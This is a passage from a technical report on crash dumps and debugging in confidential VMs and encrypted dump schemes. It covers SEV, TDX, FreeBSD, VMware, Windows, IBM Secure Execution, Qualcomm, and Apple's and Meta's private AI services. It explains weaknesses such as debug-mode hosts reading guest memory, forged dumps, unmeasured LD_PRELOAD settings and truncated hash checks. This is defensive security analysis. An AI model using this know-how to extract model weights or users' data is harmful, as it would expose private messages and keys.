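In the older SEV designs, the launch measurement is a keyed hash over several values, including the policy, so it no longer matches if the host changes the policy. SNP and TDX report the debug setting separately from the fingerprint of the guest's starting memory, so a dishonest host could start the owner's exact image with debugging on and the fingerprint would still be correct. A key server that compares only fingerprints would release the weight key to a VM that the host can read.

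The key server should therefore refuse production keys to any guest with debugging on. Developers can have a separate key for a model whose weights don't matter. The server also has to rule out an old report from a different VM. In both designs, the report has 64 bytes that the guest fills in before the hardware signs it, and the guest can use them for a hash of its own public key and a random number from the server. If the server encrypts the weight key to that public key, only the VM that produced the report can decrypt it. Since the host can't switch debugging on later, one check at the start is enough for this risk.

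### Kata, OpenHCL and NVIDIA's confidential mode

Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each group of containers in its own small VM, and Confidential Containers extends it to SNP and TDX. Programs in these containers run on the guest's kernel, so when one crashes, its dump goes wherever the guest's `core_pattern` sends it, and the host's crash handler doesn't receive it. Kata's host setting `guest_memory_dump_path` saves a guest's memory to a file when the guest's kernel panics. On an ordinary Kata VM, this file contains the containers' secrets in plaintext, but on a confidential VM, the processor's protection applies to it as to any other dump taken by the host.

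The Kata agent runs inside the guest and carries out requests from the host, such as starting a container or running a command in one. An operator who could run `gcore` on the model server through the agent could copy out the server's memory without a crash. Confidential Containers lets the guest's owner write a policy listing the requests the agent accepts. A hash of that policy can go into the attestation report (on SNP, in the field QEMU lists as `host_data`), and a key server can then release keys only to guests whose policy forbids commands from outside.

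Microsoft's OpenHCL is a software layer that runs inside the VM with more privileges than the guest operating system. It lets operating systems not written for confidential VMs run in them. OpenHCL can read the guest's memory, and its log messages help Microsoft's engineers find faults from outside the VM. In confidential VMs, its developers originally let out only log statements marked as safe, but they later reversed the default, so unmarked statements now pass. According to *cvm_tracing*, an unofficial copy of the change, the developers judged the "risks and costs" of being unable to debug production incidents too high and believed they could check the statements by hand.

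The decision changes what happens when a programmer forgets to mark a log line. Under the old default, engineers lost the line, but now the host may receive a line it shouldn't. This is far less dangerous than leaking a memory dump, because a log line contains only what a programmer chose to print. It matters more whether OpenHCL can also send the host a dump of its own processes from a confidential VM, but that is harder to establish.

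NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, have a confidential mode that shields GPU memory from the host and encrypts data moving between the VM and the card. NVIDIA also offers a developer-tools mode, which keeps the same software setup but weakens the protections so that debuggers and profilers can work. A key server for model weights should check the GPU's attestation as well as the VM's, and reject a GPU in developer-tools mode. It is less clear whether a GPU core dump succeeds in full confidential mode. If it does, the driver writes the file from inside the guest, so the weights in it are only as safe as the disk or pipe that `CUDA_COREDUMP_FILE` names.

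### When the host itself crashes

A host that runs confidential guests can crash too, and its administrators then want a dump of its kernel. In 2023 Johanna, an engineer at Amazon, reported that the crash kernel failed to start on a host with SNP enabled. The old kernel had left the hardware that controls devices' access to memory in a state the crash kernel couldn't take over. Kalra (2023), in *crypto*, proposed shutting down the SNP firmware during the panic, before the crash kernel starts.

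This didn't work while guests were running, because the firmware does not shut down with active guests. Kalra (2024), in *x86/sev*, proposed first detaching every guest from the firmware, while all the processors could still flush their caches. Borislav Petkov, a kernel maintainer, asked why anyone would allow this if guests might lose data. Sean Christopherson, who works on KVM, answered that the guests were lost anyway once the host had panicked. Kalra added that the change lets the dump capture the host's complete memory without altering the guests' contents, and Petkov (2024), in *x86/sev*, agreed that Linux needed a fix. Such a dump contains the guests' private pages only as ciphertext, but the host's secrets and the guests' shared buffers are readable.

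Early Intel processors with TDX have a hardware fault that lets a small write to a guest's private memory corrupt it, and the next read then raises a hardware error. Linux would have to reset that memory before starting a crash kernel, but it doesn't track which pages are private. Huang (2025), in *x86/kexec*, therefore made Linux kernels built with support for hosting TDX guests refuse to load a crash kernel on these machines. This applies even if TDX has not been turned on, so kdump will stop working on some hosts that run no confidential VMs.

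### Which protections attestation covers

The kdump patches for SNP guests started an argument about how much owners can rely on a launch measurement. Alexander Graf of Amazon pointed out that `kexec`, which kdump uses, can start a completely different kernel while the attestation still describes the old one. He was most concerned about updates, because an owner can't prove that a guest has moved to a repaired kernel. Vitaly Kuznetsov of Red Hat replied that loadable modules and runtime patches also change a running kernel, so he saw no reason to treat `kexec` differently. He suggested that Linux could require a valid signature on the new kernel, as it does for modules on locked-down systems.

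Both are right about the mechanism, but a signature does little to protect crash data. A genuine crash kernel signed by the distribution can still write its dump to an unencrypted disk if a configuration file specifies that disk. The owner of the weights therefore needs to know whether the measurement covers that file.

| Protection | What enforces it | What a key server can check |
|---|---|---|
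| Host can't read private memory | Processor | The type of guest, the firmware version and the debug setting |
| Host can't read registers | Processor, except on the original SEV | The same |
| Fatal-error messages contain no secrets | Guest kernel | The kernel's fingerprint, if measured |
| No crash kernel is available | Guest kernel's command line | The command line, if measured |
| Dumps go to an encrypted destination | Files and settings in the guest | Only if the measurement extends to the guest's file system |
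| The key stays out of a core dump | The model server's own code | Only if the measurement extends to the guest's file system |

On Intel processors, the MRTD register records the guest's initial configuration and firmware, and the RTMR registers record the kernel, its command line and its initial file system, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A key server that checks only MRTD would miss a changed command line. With the older AMD designs, QEMU adds hashes of the kernel, initial file system and command line to the launch measurement only if `kernel-hashes` is on. If it's off, a host that supplies the kernel directly can replace it without being detected, so the guest's own rules about dumps can't be relied on.

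An owner who wants no kernel dumps can approve only command lines without a `crashkernel=` option, which reserves the memory kdump needs to load its second kernel. Core dumps need more care, because root can change `core_pattern` long after the key server has checked the guest. The owner can put the setting in a read-only file system whose fingerprint is part of the measured command line, and provide no way to log in to the guest. Apple's and Meta's private AI services rely on similar restrictions.

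## Dumps encrypted so that only the owner can read them

A confidential VM's dump usually goes to the host's disk or network, which matters much less if software encrypts the dump first. With public-key encryption, the crashing machine needs only the public key, and the owner can keep the private key.

Some component must still work after the crash to encrypt the dump. FreeBSD's kernel encrypts its own dump as it crashes. On IBM's mainframes, trusted firmware encrypts the dump, and in 2025 a Qualcomm engineer presented a design in which the hypervisor encrypts the dumps of secure guests on Android devices.

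### A one-time key on each FreeBSD machine

FreeBSD, an open-source operating system descended from Unix, has offered encrypted kernel crash dumps since version 12.0. An administrator sets them up with `dumpon`, the command that tells the kernel where to write a dump. FreeBSD's *DUMPON(8)* gives the procedure:

1. On a trusted machine, the administrator creates an RSA key pair and copies only the public key to the server.
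2. On the server, `dumpon -k public.pem` followed by the name of a disk partition generates a random symmetric key and encrypts a copy of it with the public key.
3. If the kernel panics, it writes a header, the encrypted copy of the symmetric key, and its memory encrypted under that key.
4. After the restart, a program called `savecore` copies these into three files, normally in `/var/crash`.
5. On a machine that has the private key, `decryptcore` recovers the symmetric key and writes an ordinary dump for the debugger.

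The procedure needs two kinds of key because a 2,048-bit RSA key can encrypt at most 256 bytes at a time. A fast symmetric cipher, ChaCha20 by default, does most of the encryption.

When the kernel panics, the file system no longer works, so the kernel writes the dump directly to a partition or sends it to another server. In both cases the plaintext never leaves the machine's memory. `savecore` handles only ciphertext and needs no secret.

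According to older wording of the FreeBSD manual, `dumpon` sends the kernel both the plain and the encrypted copy of the one-time key, and running the command again replaces the key. That usually happens at boot, so a server that runs for a year keeps the same key in memory for a year. An intruder who reads kernel memory in January could decrypt the dump from a crash in November. Running `dumpon` every night would shorten each key's lifetime to a day.

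Administrators can also lose the encryption by adding a second dump device. Since version 13.0, FreeBSD has accepted a list of fallback devices, each added with its own `dumpon` command, whose `-k` option sets the public key. If an administrator omits `-k` when adding a local disk as a fallback, the kernel will write a plaintext dump there whenever the first device is unavailable.

Root can replace the public key, because it is set in an ordinary configuration file. This is of little use to an intruder who already controls the running server and can read its memory, but someone who can change a company's server template could then open the dump from every later crash on servers built from it. The owner would find out only when decryption failed, and might blame a damaged file.

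### No proof of where the dump came from

According to the manual, the scheme protects only confidentiality. Whoever receives the dump cannot tell whether it is intact or which machine produced it. ChaCha20 combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Someone with write access to the stored file and a good guess at the kernel's layout could change an address in the crash record without any key, and point engineers to the wrong function.

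Forging a whole dump is even easier, because the public key isn't secret. Anyone who has it can invent a dump, encrypt it correctly and leave it in the crash directory. Such a file might be hostile, like the forged Apport reports that could overwrite an engineer's files. The manual's only test for successful decryption is that the debugger prints no errors.

An authenticated cipher would detect changes made by anyone who handles the file afterwards, because that person doesn't know the one-time key. It would not stop forgery, because the forger chooses the key. Preventing forgery would take a signature, and the crashing machine would have to hold the signing key in the same memory that the dump exposes to the engineers.

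### ESXi and Windows Server

VMware's ESXi is a hypervisor that companies install directly on their servers. If a customer uses VMware's virtual machine encryption, ESXi encrypts its own core dumps automatically, according to *Encrypted core dump following ESXi host PSOD* from Broadcom, which owns VMware. The encryption is useful because such a dump may include passwords and cryptographic keys, as Broadcom's *Data collected when gathering diagnostic information from vSphere products* acknowledges.

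| | FreeBSD | VMware ESXi | Windows Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that encrypts the dump | One symmetric key per run of `dumpon` | The host's key, or the VM's own key for an encrypted VM | A new symmetric key for each dump |
| What is needed to open it | The operator's RSA private key | The same symmetric key, from a key provider | The administrator's RSA private key |
| Where someone can open it | Any machine with the private key | The host that crashed | Any machine with the private key |
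| Who can change the key | Root on the server | Whoever controls the key provider | An administrator of the server |
| Check on integrity | None | Unclear | Unclear |

ESXi encrypts the dump with a symmetric key that it has already cached, rather than with a public key. After the restart, the key provider tries to send that key to the host again, and an administrator can then decrypt the dump there. The owner therefore has only as much control over the dumps as over the key provider, and cannot read a dump if its key is lost. VMware advises against custom keys because the provider may send the host a different key after the restart.

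The scheme is harder to maintain when the customer needs help from VMware, which cannot decrypt the dump. *Gathering core dump files when encryption is enabled* (2017) notes that there is little point in sending VMware a file it can't read. The administrator can therefore choose a password while collecting a support package, and ESXi re-encrypts the dumps so that the password opens them. In VMware's instructions for version 6.5, decryption requires the password and a key file stored at the top level of the package. Because the key file is in the package, only the password protects the dump outside the company. Anyone who copies the package can keep guessing the password indefinitely, and an administrator who types it into the support ticket gives everyone who can read the ticket access to the dump.

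VMware does not encrypt dumps of vCenter Server, the program that manages the hosts. With some key providers, vCenter supplies the hosts' keys, so an unencrypted vCenter dump could contain the keys that decrypt the hosts' dumps. VMware suggests that customers consider turning off core dumps on vCenter, which seems right for those who rely on encryption elsewhere.

The Windows Server design is similar to FreeBSD's. According to Microsoft's *About dump encryption*, Windows generates a symmetric key for each dump and encrypts that key with a 2,048-bit RSA public key, which an administrator has stored in the registry (the Windows settings database). If Windows can't start the encryption, for example because the public key has the wrong format, it records an event and writes no dumps. This is the safer way to fail, but an engineer may discover the mistake only after a crash, when there is no dump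 to examine. Microsoft also tells administrators to turn off Windows Error Reporting, which cannot read encrypted dumps.

Microsoft built this feature for what it calls a guarded fabric, a group of hosts running virtual machines that the hosts' own administrators should not be able to read. A host administrator who could swap the public key would have a way into every VM on the host. To prevent this, Microsoft uses the Host Guardian Service, a server that checks each host before releasing the keys to start these VMs. Microsoft's *HgsAttestation Module* lists a command that adds an authorised dump encryption key to the service, which lets the owner check the choice of key from outside the host. According to Entrust, which sells hardware security modules for use with the service, Microsoft has deprecated the service and does not support it on Windows Server 2025.

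### IBM's dump of a guest the host cannot read

A kernel can encrypt its own dump only if it still works well enough to write one. In a talk on Secure Execution, IBM's design for confidential VMs on its Z mainframes, two IBM engineers listed cases where a guest kernel can't, such as a bug in memory management or a failure early in boot (Eiden and Hartmayer, 2022, *Attestation and Confidential Dump for IBM® Secure Execution on Linux*). Dumping from inside the guest also changes its state, needs spare memory, and works only if someone set it up beforehand. The host could dump the guest without these problems, but it mustn't see the guest's contents.

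IBM solves this with the Ultravisor, a layer of firmware and hardware that sits above the hypervisor and protects the guest's memory and registers. The Ultravisor encrypts the dump for the guest's owner using a symmetric key that they share, called the Customer Communication Key. According to IBM's *pvimg*, the key is a file of exactly 32 bytes, and the openSUSE manual describes it as an AES-256 key.

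The owner delivers the key inside the guest's boot image. On a trusted machine, the owner combines their private key with the public key of the mainframe that will run the guest. The Ultravisor on that mainframe combines its private key with the owner's public key and derives the same secret, so it can open the image and the host can't. The image's header contains the Customer Communication Key and a flag that permits dumps.

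When an operator runs `virsh dump` on the host, QEMU stops the guest's virtual processors and the host follows the three steps in the Linux kernel document *s390 (IBM Z) Protected Virtualization dumps*.

- Initiation: the Ultravisor generates random seeds and derives the keys with which it will encrypt the dump data.
- Data gathering: the host asks for the encrypted registers of each virtual processor, then for metadata about the memory, one megabyte at a time. For a guest with 64 GB that means 65,536 requests.
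- Finalization: the Ultravisor returns the data needed for decryption, including the keys to the guest's memory, in encrypted form. Without this step, nobody can open the dump.

The host reads the memory itself without any special request. Hosts often move a guest's memory to disk to free space, and before a Secure Execution host can do that, the Ultravisor encrypts the page and gives the host the ciphertext, which IBM calls exporting the page. A dump uses the same ciphertext, whether the page was just exported or was already in swap space, because an exported page can't change until the Ultravisor takes it back and decrypts it for the guest.

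The metadata makes this possible. The Ultravisor encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a storage cipher mode that mixes a number called a tweak into each block, so that equal data in two places gives different ciphertext. Decryption therefore needs the tweaks as well as the key, and the data-gathering step collects them. The Ultravisor has to protect only the tweaks' secret part, the registers and a few keys for the owner, rather than encrypt 64 GB a second time under a new key, which would keep the guest stopped for longer.

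### What stays readable, and what the owner must permit

The dump file also contains, in plaintext, information about each processor that the host already had. It is included because the Ultravisor sometimes needs the hypervisor's help to carry out an instruction for the guest, and if the dump happens during such an instruction, the encrypted registers can be incomplete. A bit in the data marks these cases, and the engineer uses the hypervisor's copy to fill in the missing values. The host learns nothing new from writing this information to the file, but anyone who handles the file later can read it without a key.

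The same is true of the buffers the guest shares with the host for disk and network traffic. IBM's example configuration gives them 262,144 slots, which take up 512 MB at Linux's slot size of two kilobytes.

Dumps are off by default. The owner has to enable them when building the image, and either supply a Customer Communication Key or allow for one later. Frank (2022) explains in *s390x*, the QEMU change that added the feature, that the flag in the image header must permit the dump. This flag is safer than the host-supplied debug setting on AMD and Intel processors because it is part of an image that the host can't alter, and because the host gets only ciphertext even when the flag is on.

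If a vendor builds a guest image with dumps enabled and a tenant runs it, the vendor holds the key that decrypts dumps of the tenant's memory. The vendor would still need the dump file, which only the host's operator can produce, but the tenant may not want to rely on the vendor and operator staying separate. IBM's *Preventing SEL guest dumps* describes how the tenant can send the Ultravisor a protected request that forbids dumps of that guest. On the newer z17 machines, the tenant can instead insert a different Customer Communication Key with the command in s390-tools' *pvsecret-create-update-cck* (2025), provided the vendor allowed this when building the image. A vendor can also build an image that permits dumps but leaves the key to be filled in later, so the vendor never has a key that decrypts customers' dumps.

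This design also protects integrity less well than confidentiality. AES-XTS has no check for changes, so if someone alters a 16-byte block of the stored memory, it decrypts to nonsense and the tool can't detect the change from the cipher alone. Unlike with FreeBSD's stream cipher, an attacker can't choose what the altered block decrypts to. The only guarantee in the kernel documentation is that nobody but the owner can read the dump.

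The design also gives the engineer more data than a filtered kdump would. The host can't distinguish free pages from pages that contain keys, and IBM's *Using virsh dump to create dumps on KVM hosts* confirms that nobody can filter the dump before decrypting it. A dump of a model server taken this way therefore includes its whole heap, with any copy of the weight decryption key. The guest's own kdump can leave all of that out, and IBM considers it protected because the crash kernel also runs in Secure Execution.

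### Qualcomm's smaller dump for phones

On some Android devices, a hypervisor runs a secure guest beside Android, the host, and prevents Android from accessing the guest's memory. *Ramdump for Trusted VMs* (Zhang, 2025), presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes Qualcomm's way of collecting crash data from such a guest. Full dumps are a problem for a phone maker even if they are perfectly encrypted, because thousands of devices would each have to store and upload them. The guest must also restart quickly, which it can't do while saving its memory.

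Qualcomm's answer is to collect only selected regions of the guest's memory. The host side gathers them and the hypervisor encrypts them. The guest does not start a crash kernel, so it doesn't need to set aside memory for one. Qualcomm calls the result a minidump, although it is not a file in the Windows format. Zhang compared it with kdump:

| | kdump | Qualcomm's design |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dump | 200 MB | 1.14 MB |
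| Time to take it | 8.5 seconds | 0.27 seconds |
| Reserved memory | 31 MB | 4 KB |

For 10,000 crashes, the uploads would shrink from 2 terabytes to 11.4 gigabytes. The reduction comes entirely from collecting less and doing without the second kernel, not from encryption. The new method is slower per megabyte, at about 4 megabytes a second compared with kdump's 24. The comparison doesn't measure how many faults an engineer could diagnose from the smaller file, which would matter most to a developer choosing between the two.

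Listing the regions to include in a dump is safer than marking regions to exclude with `MADV_DONTDUMP`, because a region the programmer forgets to list stays out of the dump, while a key they forget to mark ends up in it. The drawback is that a forgotten region may leave evidence missing. Keys can still get in through a selected region, such as a stack or a log buffer, but a thief would have 1.14 MB to search rather than the guest's whole memory.

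The weak point is the key. Zhang writes that the hypervisor encrypts the memory, which he says makes the design more secure than kdump, but he doesn't say whose key it uses. If it is a public key built into the hypervisor, only whoever signs the hypervisor's software can replace it, which would be stricter control than FreeBSD's configuration file or the Windows registry provides. If it is a symmetric key stored on each phone, someone who extracts it could decrypt that phone's dumps, and perhaps those of every phone if they all share one key. Zhang doesn't describe an integrity check. The "owner" who can read the file is presumably the phone maker or Qualcomm, so the person carrying the phone could not see what their own device had sent.

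Qualcomm would like to base later versions on meminspect, a proposed Linux mechanism for registering regions of kernel memory for inspection. Meminspect grew out of Qualcomm's earlier driver (Ojha (2026), in *Introduce meminspect*). In July 2026 the Linux maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes responded to the third version by asking for a compelling case, support from other developers and confidence that somebody would maintain the code, none of which he thought the patches had shown (Stoakes (2026), in *Re*). The review also included a security objection to giving drivers a list of memory ranges, on the grounds that drivers are notorious for misusing such things (Linux kernel mailing list (2026), in *Re*).

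### When an engineer opens the file

Someone has to decrypt the dump before it can be used, and the result is an ordinary file. FreeBSD's `decryptcore` and Microsoft's `KernelDumpDecrypt.exe` both write an unencrypted kernel dump. If someone decrypts a dump in a debugging environment like Microsoft's, the plaintext copy is as exposed as a dump that was never encrypted.

IBM's *The zgetdump tool* describes a way to avoid writing a decrypted copy to disk. An engineer can mount the encrypted dump so that it appears as a readable file, and the tool decrypts each part only when the debugger reads it. IBM recommends this for large dumps because the engineer doesn't have to wait for the whole file to be decrypted. It also leaves no plaintext file on the disk or in a backup after the engineer unmounts the dump. An intruder in the engineer's account could still read the whole dump while it was mounted.

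The decryption key needs more care than any single dump because it decrypts all of them. Microsoft's tool looks for the private key in the engineer's certificate store, which puts the key and the dumps in the same place. A group that took over that account, as Storm-0558 did with one Microsoft engineer's, could read every dump encrypted to that key, including files it had copied years before. An owner can also require IBM's Customer Communication Key for requests that add secrets to a running guest, so an engineer who receives it to debug one crash may get more power over the guest than anyone intended. Owners can limit the damage by giving each image its own key.

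With FreeBSD's format, an engineer can decrypt a dump without holding the private key. That key is needed only to decrypt the dump's one-time key, and `savecore` stores the encrypted one-time key in a short separate file. A company could keep the private key in a hardware security module, have engineers submit the short file, and return the one-time key for that dump alone. `decryptcore` reads the private key from a file, so the company would have to write its own software for this. It would then have a record of who opened which dump and when, which Microsoft lacked in the Storm-0558 case.

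The same service could decrypt the dump, remove the pages that belong to ordinary processes, and pass on only the kernel's part. Most engineers investigating a kernel fault would not need the rest. Any who do will have to request the full file, probably during an overnight outage, so the company needs to decide beforehand who can approve the request.

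## Crash data in Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing

Encrypting a dump hides it from everyone except the holder of the key, who is usually the company running the server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing run AI models on users' data on the companies' own servers, and each company promises that it cannot see that data. A dump that company engineers could decrypt would break that promise, so they need other ways to find faults.

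Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that an iPhone or Mac can't handle by itself. Meta introduced Private Processing in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). It provides optional WhatsApp features, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers normally carry only ciphertext.

### What may leave an Apple server

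In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, Apple requires that collecting server metrics and error logs not undermine privacy. It also rules out privileged interfaces that would let the staff who run the service bypass the privacy protections.

Apple's servers, which it calls nodes, have no general-purpose logging mechanism, according to a passage reprinted by Gruber (2024). On an ordinary server, programmers can log any text, and error messages often include the input that caused the error. An Apple node can send out only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics", and several independent layers of review are meant to catch anything that could expose user data. For example, if a log record has fields for a time, an error code and a function name, an engineer who also wants the user's prompt has to add a field, which gives reviewers a chance to refuse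 it.

Apple leaves the shell (the command line) and debugging tools out of its Private Cloud Compute nodes. No one can turn on Developer Mode, the setting that lets developers run and debug their own software on Apple devices. Engineers therefore can't log in to a node and copy a running program's memory, as they could with `gcore` on Linux.

Apple's rule would not let a core dump leave a node, because a dump has no fields fixed in advance. But the rule doesn't specify whether a crashed program leaves a dump on the node, or which details of a crash Apple has approved for sending. Part of the answer is in the source code of `splunkloggingd`, the program that filters the logs a node sends out. Apple has released that code, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

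### Meta's log filters

Private Processing runs in confidential VMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A phone connects to one VM, the orchestrator, which passes the request to other VMs that run the models with vLLM. At launch, Meta acknowledged that debugging tools "can be at odds with the goal of confidential computing" and might accidentally leak messages, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

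Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version, October 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. Operating system logs, which should include the kernel's messages about crashed programs, may not leave the VM. An unfiltered copy of each message from Meta's own services goes to a file inside the VM. Another copy goes to an export program, which sends it out only if it matches a list of permitted patterns.

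The developers of each service write its patterns and must choose messages that contain no user data. If they omit a message, it doesn't reach the logs, but no user data leaks. OpenHCL's developers abandoned a similar default because it made production faults too hard to debug. A pattern that is too broad can still leak user data. For example, one that permitted "could not parse" followed by any text would let through whatever the programmer had put there.

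The filter does not apply while a VM is starting. The VM can send any log message until it has created its encryption key pair and tied it to the attestation report. No user's phone can have sent the VM anything before that point, so engineers can see everything about a failed start without seeing users' messages. The VM cannot return to this phase without a restart.

Some logs are structured records, with fields such as a request ID, an error class and a stack trace. The application's own code removes sensitive data before it builds these records, and Meta says the main purpose is to redact error traces correctly. This relies more on each application's programmers, because any sensitive data their redaction code misses goes directly into the record.

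Meta exports numeric counters from its services without filtering them because it considers them free of user data. Their numeric format is reasonable protection against accidental leaks, since a programmer is unlikely to put a message into a counter by mistake. It would not stop a malicious programmer, because four 64-bit counters can hold a 32-byte key. Meta relies on a review of every exported counter to guard against that. For the operating system, it exports only totals for the whole VM, such as processor and memory use, at intervals it considers safe.

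### Crash reports without unknown stack frames

Nobody can log in to a production VM through SSH or a console. Engineers send requests to a small service inside the VM called TEE Secure Analysis, which offers a fixed set of diagnostic commands and rate-limits some of them. Software outside the VM decides which engineers may call the service. An insider who controlled that software could give more people access, but only to those commands.

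Its crash reports leave out every stack frame that it cannot match to a known function. A frame is one function call's section of the stack, including its return address. If a program has written too much data into a buffer, part of a user's message may have overwritten that address, and the report would then list eight characters of the message as an address. Breakpad's `sanitize_stacks` option removes such values for the same reason.

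The rule removes evidence that would help engineers diagnose a buffer overrun. After an overrun, the unmatched frames are often the ones closest to the fault, and their bytes could show what overwrote the stack.

Meta's white paper does not mention core dumps or kdump, so it isn't clear what happens if vLLM crashes and the guest's kernel tries to write vLLM's memory to a file. The VMs keep no persistent data and Meta restarts them regularly, so a dump inside one should disappear at the next restart, and the log filters would block it. But the VMs receive software packages through a folder they share with the host, and a dump in any folder the host can read would expose several users' messages at once.

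### What the auditors examined

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, of which eight are high severity and none are about core dumps. The team did not review the log filtering, which is the main control on crash data, so the audit gives no assurance about it. NCC Group (2025) separately assessed the message summarisation service.

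The audit covers the processor's debug setting, which would let the host decrypt a guest's memory. WhatsApp already refused to connect to a VM with debugging on, but it did not require ciphertext hiding, a newer AMD feature that guards against attacks such as CipherLeaks. Meta answered that its kernel did not yet support that feature.

The consultants also checked the serial console, where a failing Linux kernel may print its registers. Production images did not set the option for console access, and the kernel's configuration kept the boot log off the console. But the VM exposed the console's input and output ports to the host. The consultants recommended blocking such ports, as Intel's TDX kernel does outside debug mode, and Meta resolved the wider finding about exposed ports. The report does not cover what the console shows after a panic.

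A more serious finding concerned configuration files that the host supplied to the VM. One file set environment variables for a service in the guest, and the attestation measurement did not cover that file. An insider could have set `LD_PRELOAD` in it to make the service load a malicious library as root, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The library could have read users' messages from memory without a crash.

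Meta now accepts only safe characters in these environment variables and rejects dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). A character check alone would not be enough for a model server, because setting `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 1 turns on GPU dumps using only safe characters. The safest rule is to accept only variable names on an approved list.

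One unresolved finding about fault data was that WhatsApp on Android could log the body of a server's reply if the reply carried an error code or the app could not parse it. Meta engineers with the right permissions could read these logs in plain text, and an internal specification set their retention period at 30 or 90 days. The filters inside the VM cannot prevent this, because the logging happens on the user's phone, after the VM has correctly sent the reply.

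Hess and colleagues rated the problem low, and an error reply may contain no private data. Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible. By launch, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. The other eight were of low or informational severity, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta deliberately left them open.

### How an outsider can check the rules

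Apple and Meta both record measurements of their software in a public log. A user's device checks a server's attestation against the log and refuses to send data to software that isn't listed. This forces the company to list whatever it runs, so researchers can look for a dump setting or a careless log filter, but it does not prove that the software is safe.

An ordinary user can start the check on Meta's system, because WhatsApp can record a report of each request for the user to export from the phone. The report includes the VM's attestation report and the log entry's signature from Cloudflare, which maintains the log. A researcher can match the measurement in the attestation report to a software image, obtain that image from Meta and unpack it.

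AMD's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel command line and the initial file system, which contains a hash of the main file system. A researcher can therefore read the VM's `core_pattern` setting and look for a `crashkernel=` option, which could answer the question the white paper leaves open.

| Rule | What an outsider can examine | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: only specified logs and metrics leave a node | Source code of `splunkloggingd`, and a released version running in Apple's research environment | A test covers only the faults the researcher thinks of |
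| Apple: no shell or debugging tools | The files in a release | Someone has to inspect each new release |
| Meta: only permitted log messages leave a VM | The patterns in the VM image, and the redaction code in the application's image | Meta gives images only to eligible researchers |
| Meta: crash reports omit unmatched frames | The diagnostic service's program in the VM image | Researchers may have only compiled code |
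| Meta: debugging is off | The policy field in an exported attestation report | It says nothing about software inside the VM |
| Meta: core dumps | The kernel command line and dump settings in the image | There is no published rule to compare them with |

Apple's research environment runs on a Mac and lets people inspect releases, check that the log is consistent, start a release in a virtual machine and send requests to its model, according to SecurityWeek. To test whether crash data exposes prompts, a researcher could send a prompt containing an unusual string, make the model program crash, and search everything the node sends out for that string. Apple also publishes an auditor's report on its controls (Apple, 2026), but it covers the system that provisions the nodes, so it is no substitute for this test.

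Meta said it would publish the images so that researchers could report cases where they believed "logs could leak user data", according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025). The white paper allows a delay when an image includes a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret, and researchers typically get those images within 90 days. Base images expire within weeks, so Meta may retire a delayed image before any outsider sees it.

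Researchers also can't rebuild Meta's images from public source code. Hess and colleagues described how an engineer could alter the startup software so that it compares only four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The engineer would then need only about four billion attempts to find a malicious file that passes the check, which a computer can do easily, and ordinary tests wouldn't detect the change. Meta has since automated its builds and begun recording where each program came from, but the consultants considered the finding only partly resolved.

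Until the audit, phones also accepted measurements from any of the logs that Cloudflare kept for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored. An insider could have listed a test image that recorded users' messages, and phones would have connected to it. Meta fixed this by making phones check which log an entry comes from. The log lacks the cryptographic links that would reveal a rewritten entry, so Cloudflare and Meta could still collude to show different histories to different people. Meta says later versions will not depend on trusting one outside company.

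### Diagnosing a fault without the user's data

An engineer at Meta would probably learn of a crash from a counter, then look at the error class and the redacted stack trace. These show which function failed, and that is often enough to diagnose the fault. For example, vLLM's developers used a dump containing no GPU memory to find the line where a GPU was stuck. The engineer can then try to reproduce the fault in a test VM with invented messages, where a full core dump would not expose any user's data.

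This fails when only one user's messages cause the crash. The orchestrator keeps no copy of a request after answering it, so the input that would reproduce the fault is gone. The user might be able to help by exporting a report from WhatsApp, which includes the messages sent for processing and the reply. Choosing to send that report to Meta would be a much more informed decision than agreeing to upload a crash file. But these reports are off by default, and a user would normally have to turn them on before the fault happened.

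Meta's white paper does not report how many faults its engineers fail to diagnose under these rules. The company evidently finds the subject important, since a June 2026 conference talk about Private Processing by Hui (2026) listed "Debugging CVMs in production" (confidential VMs) among its topics.
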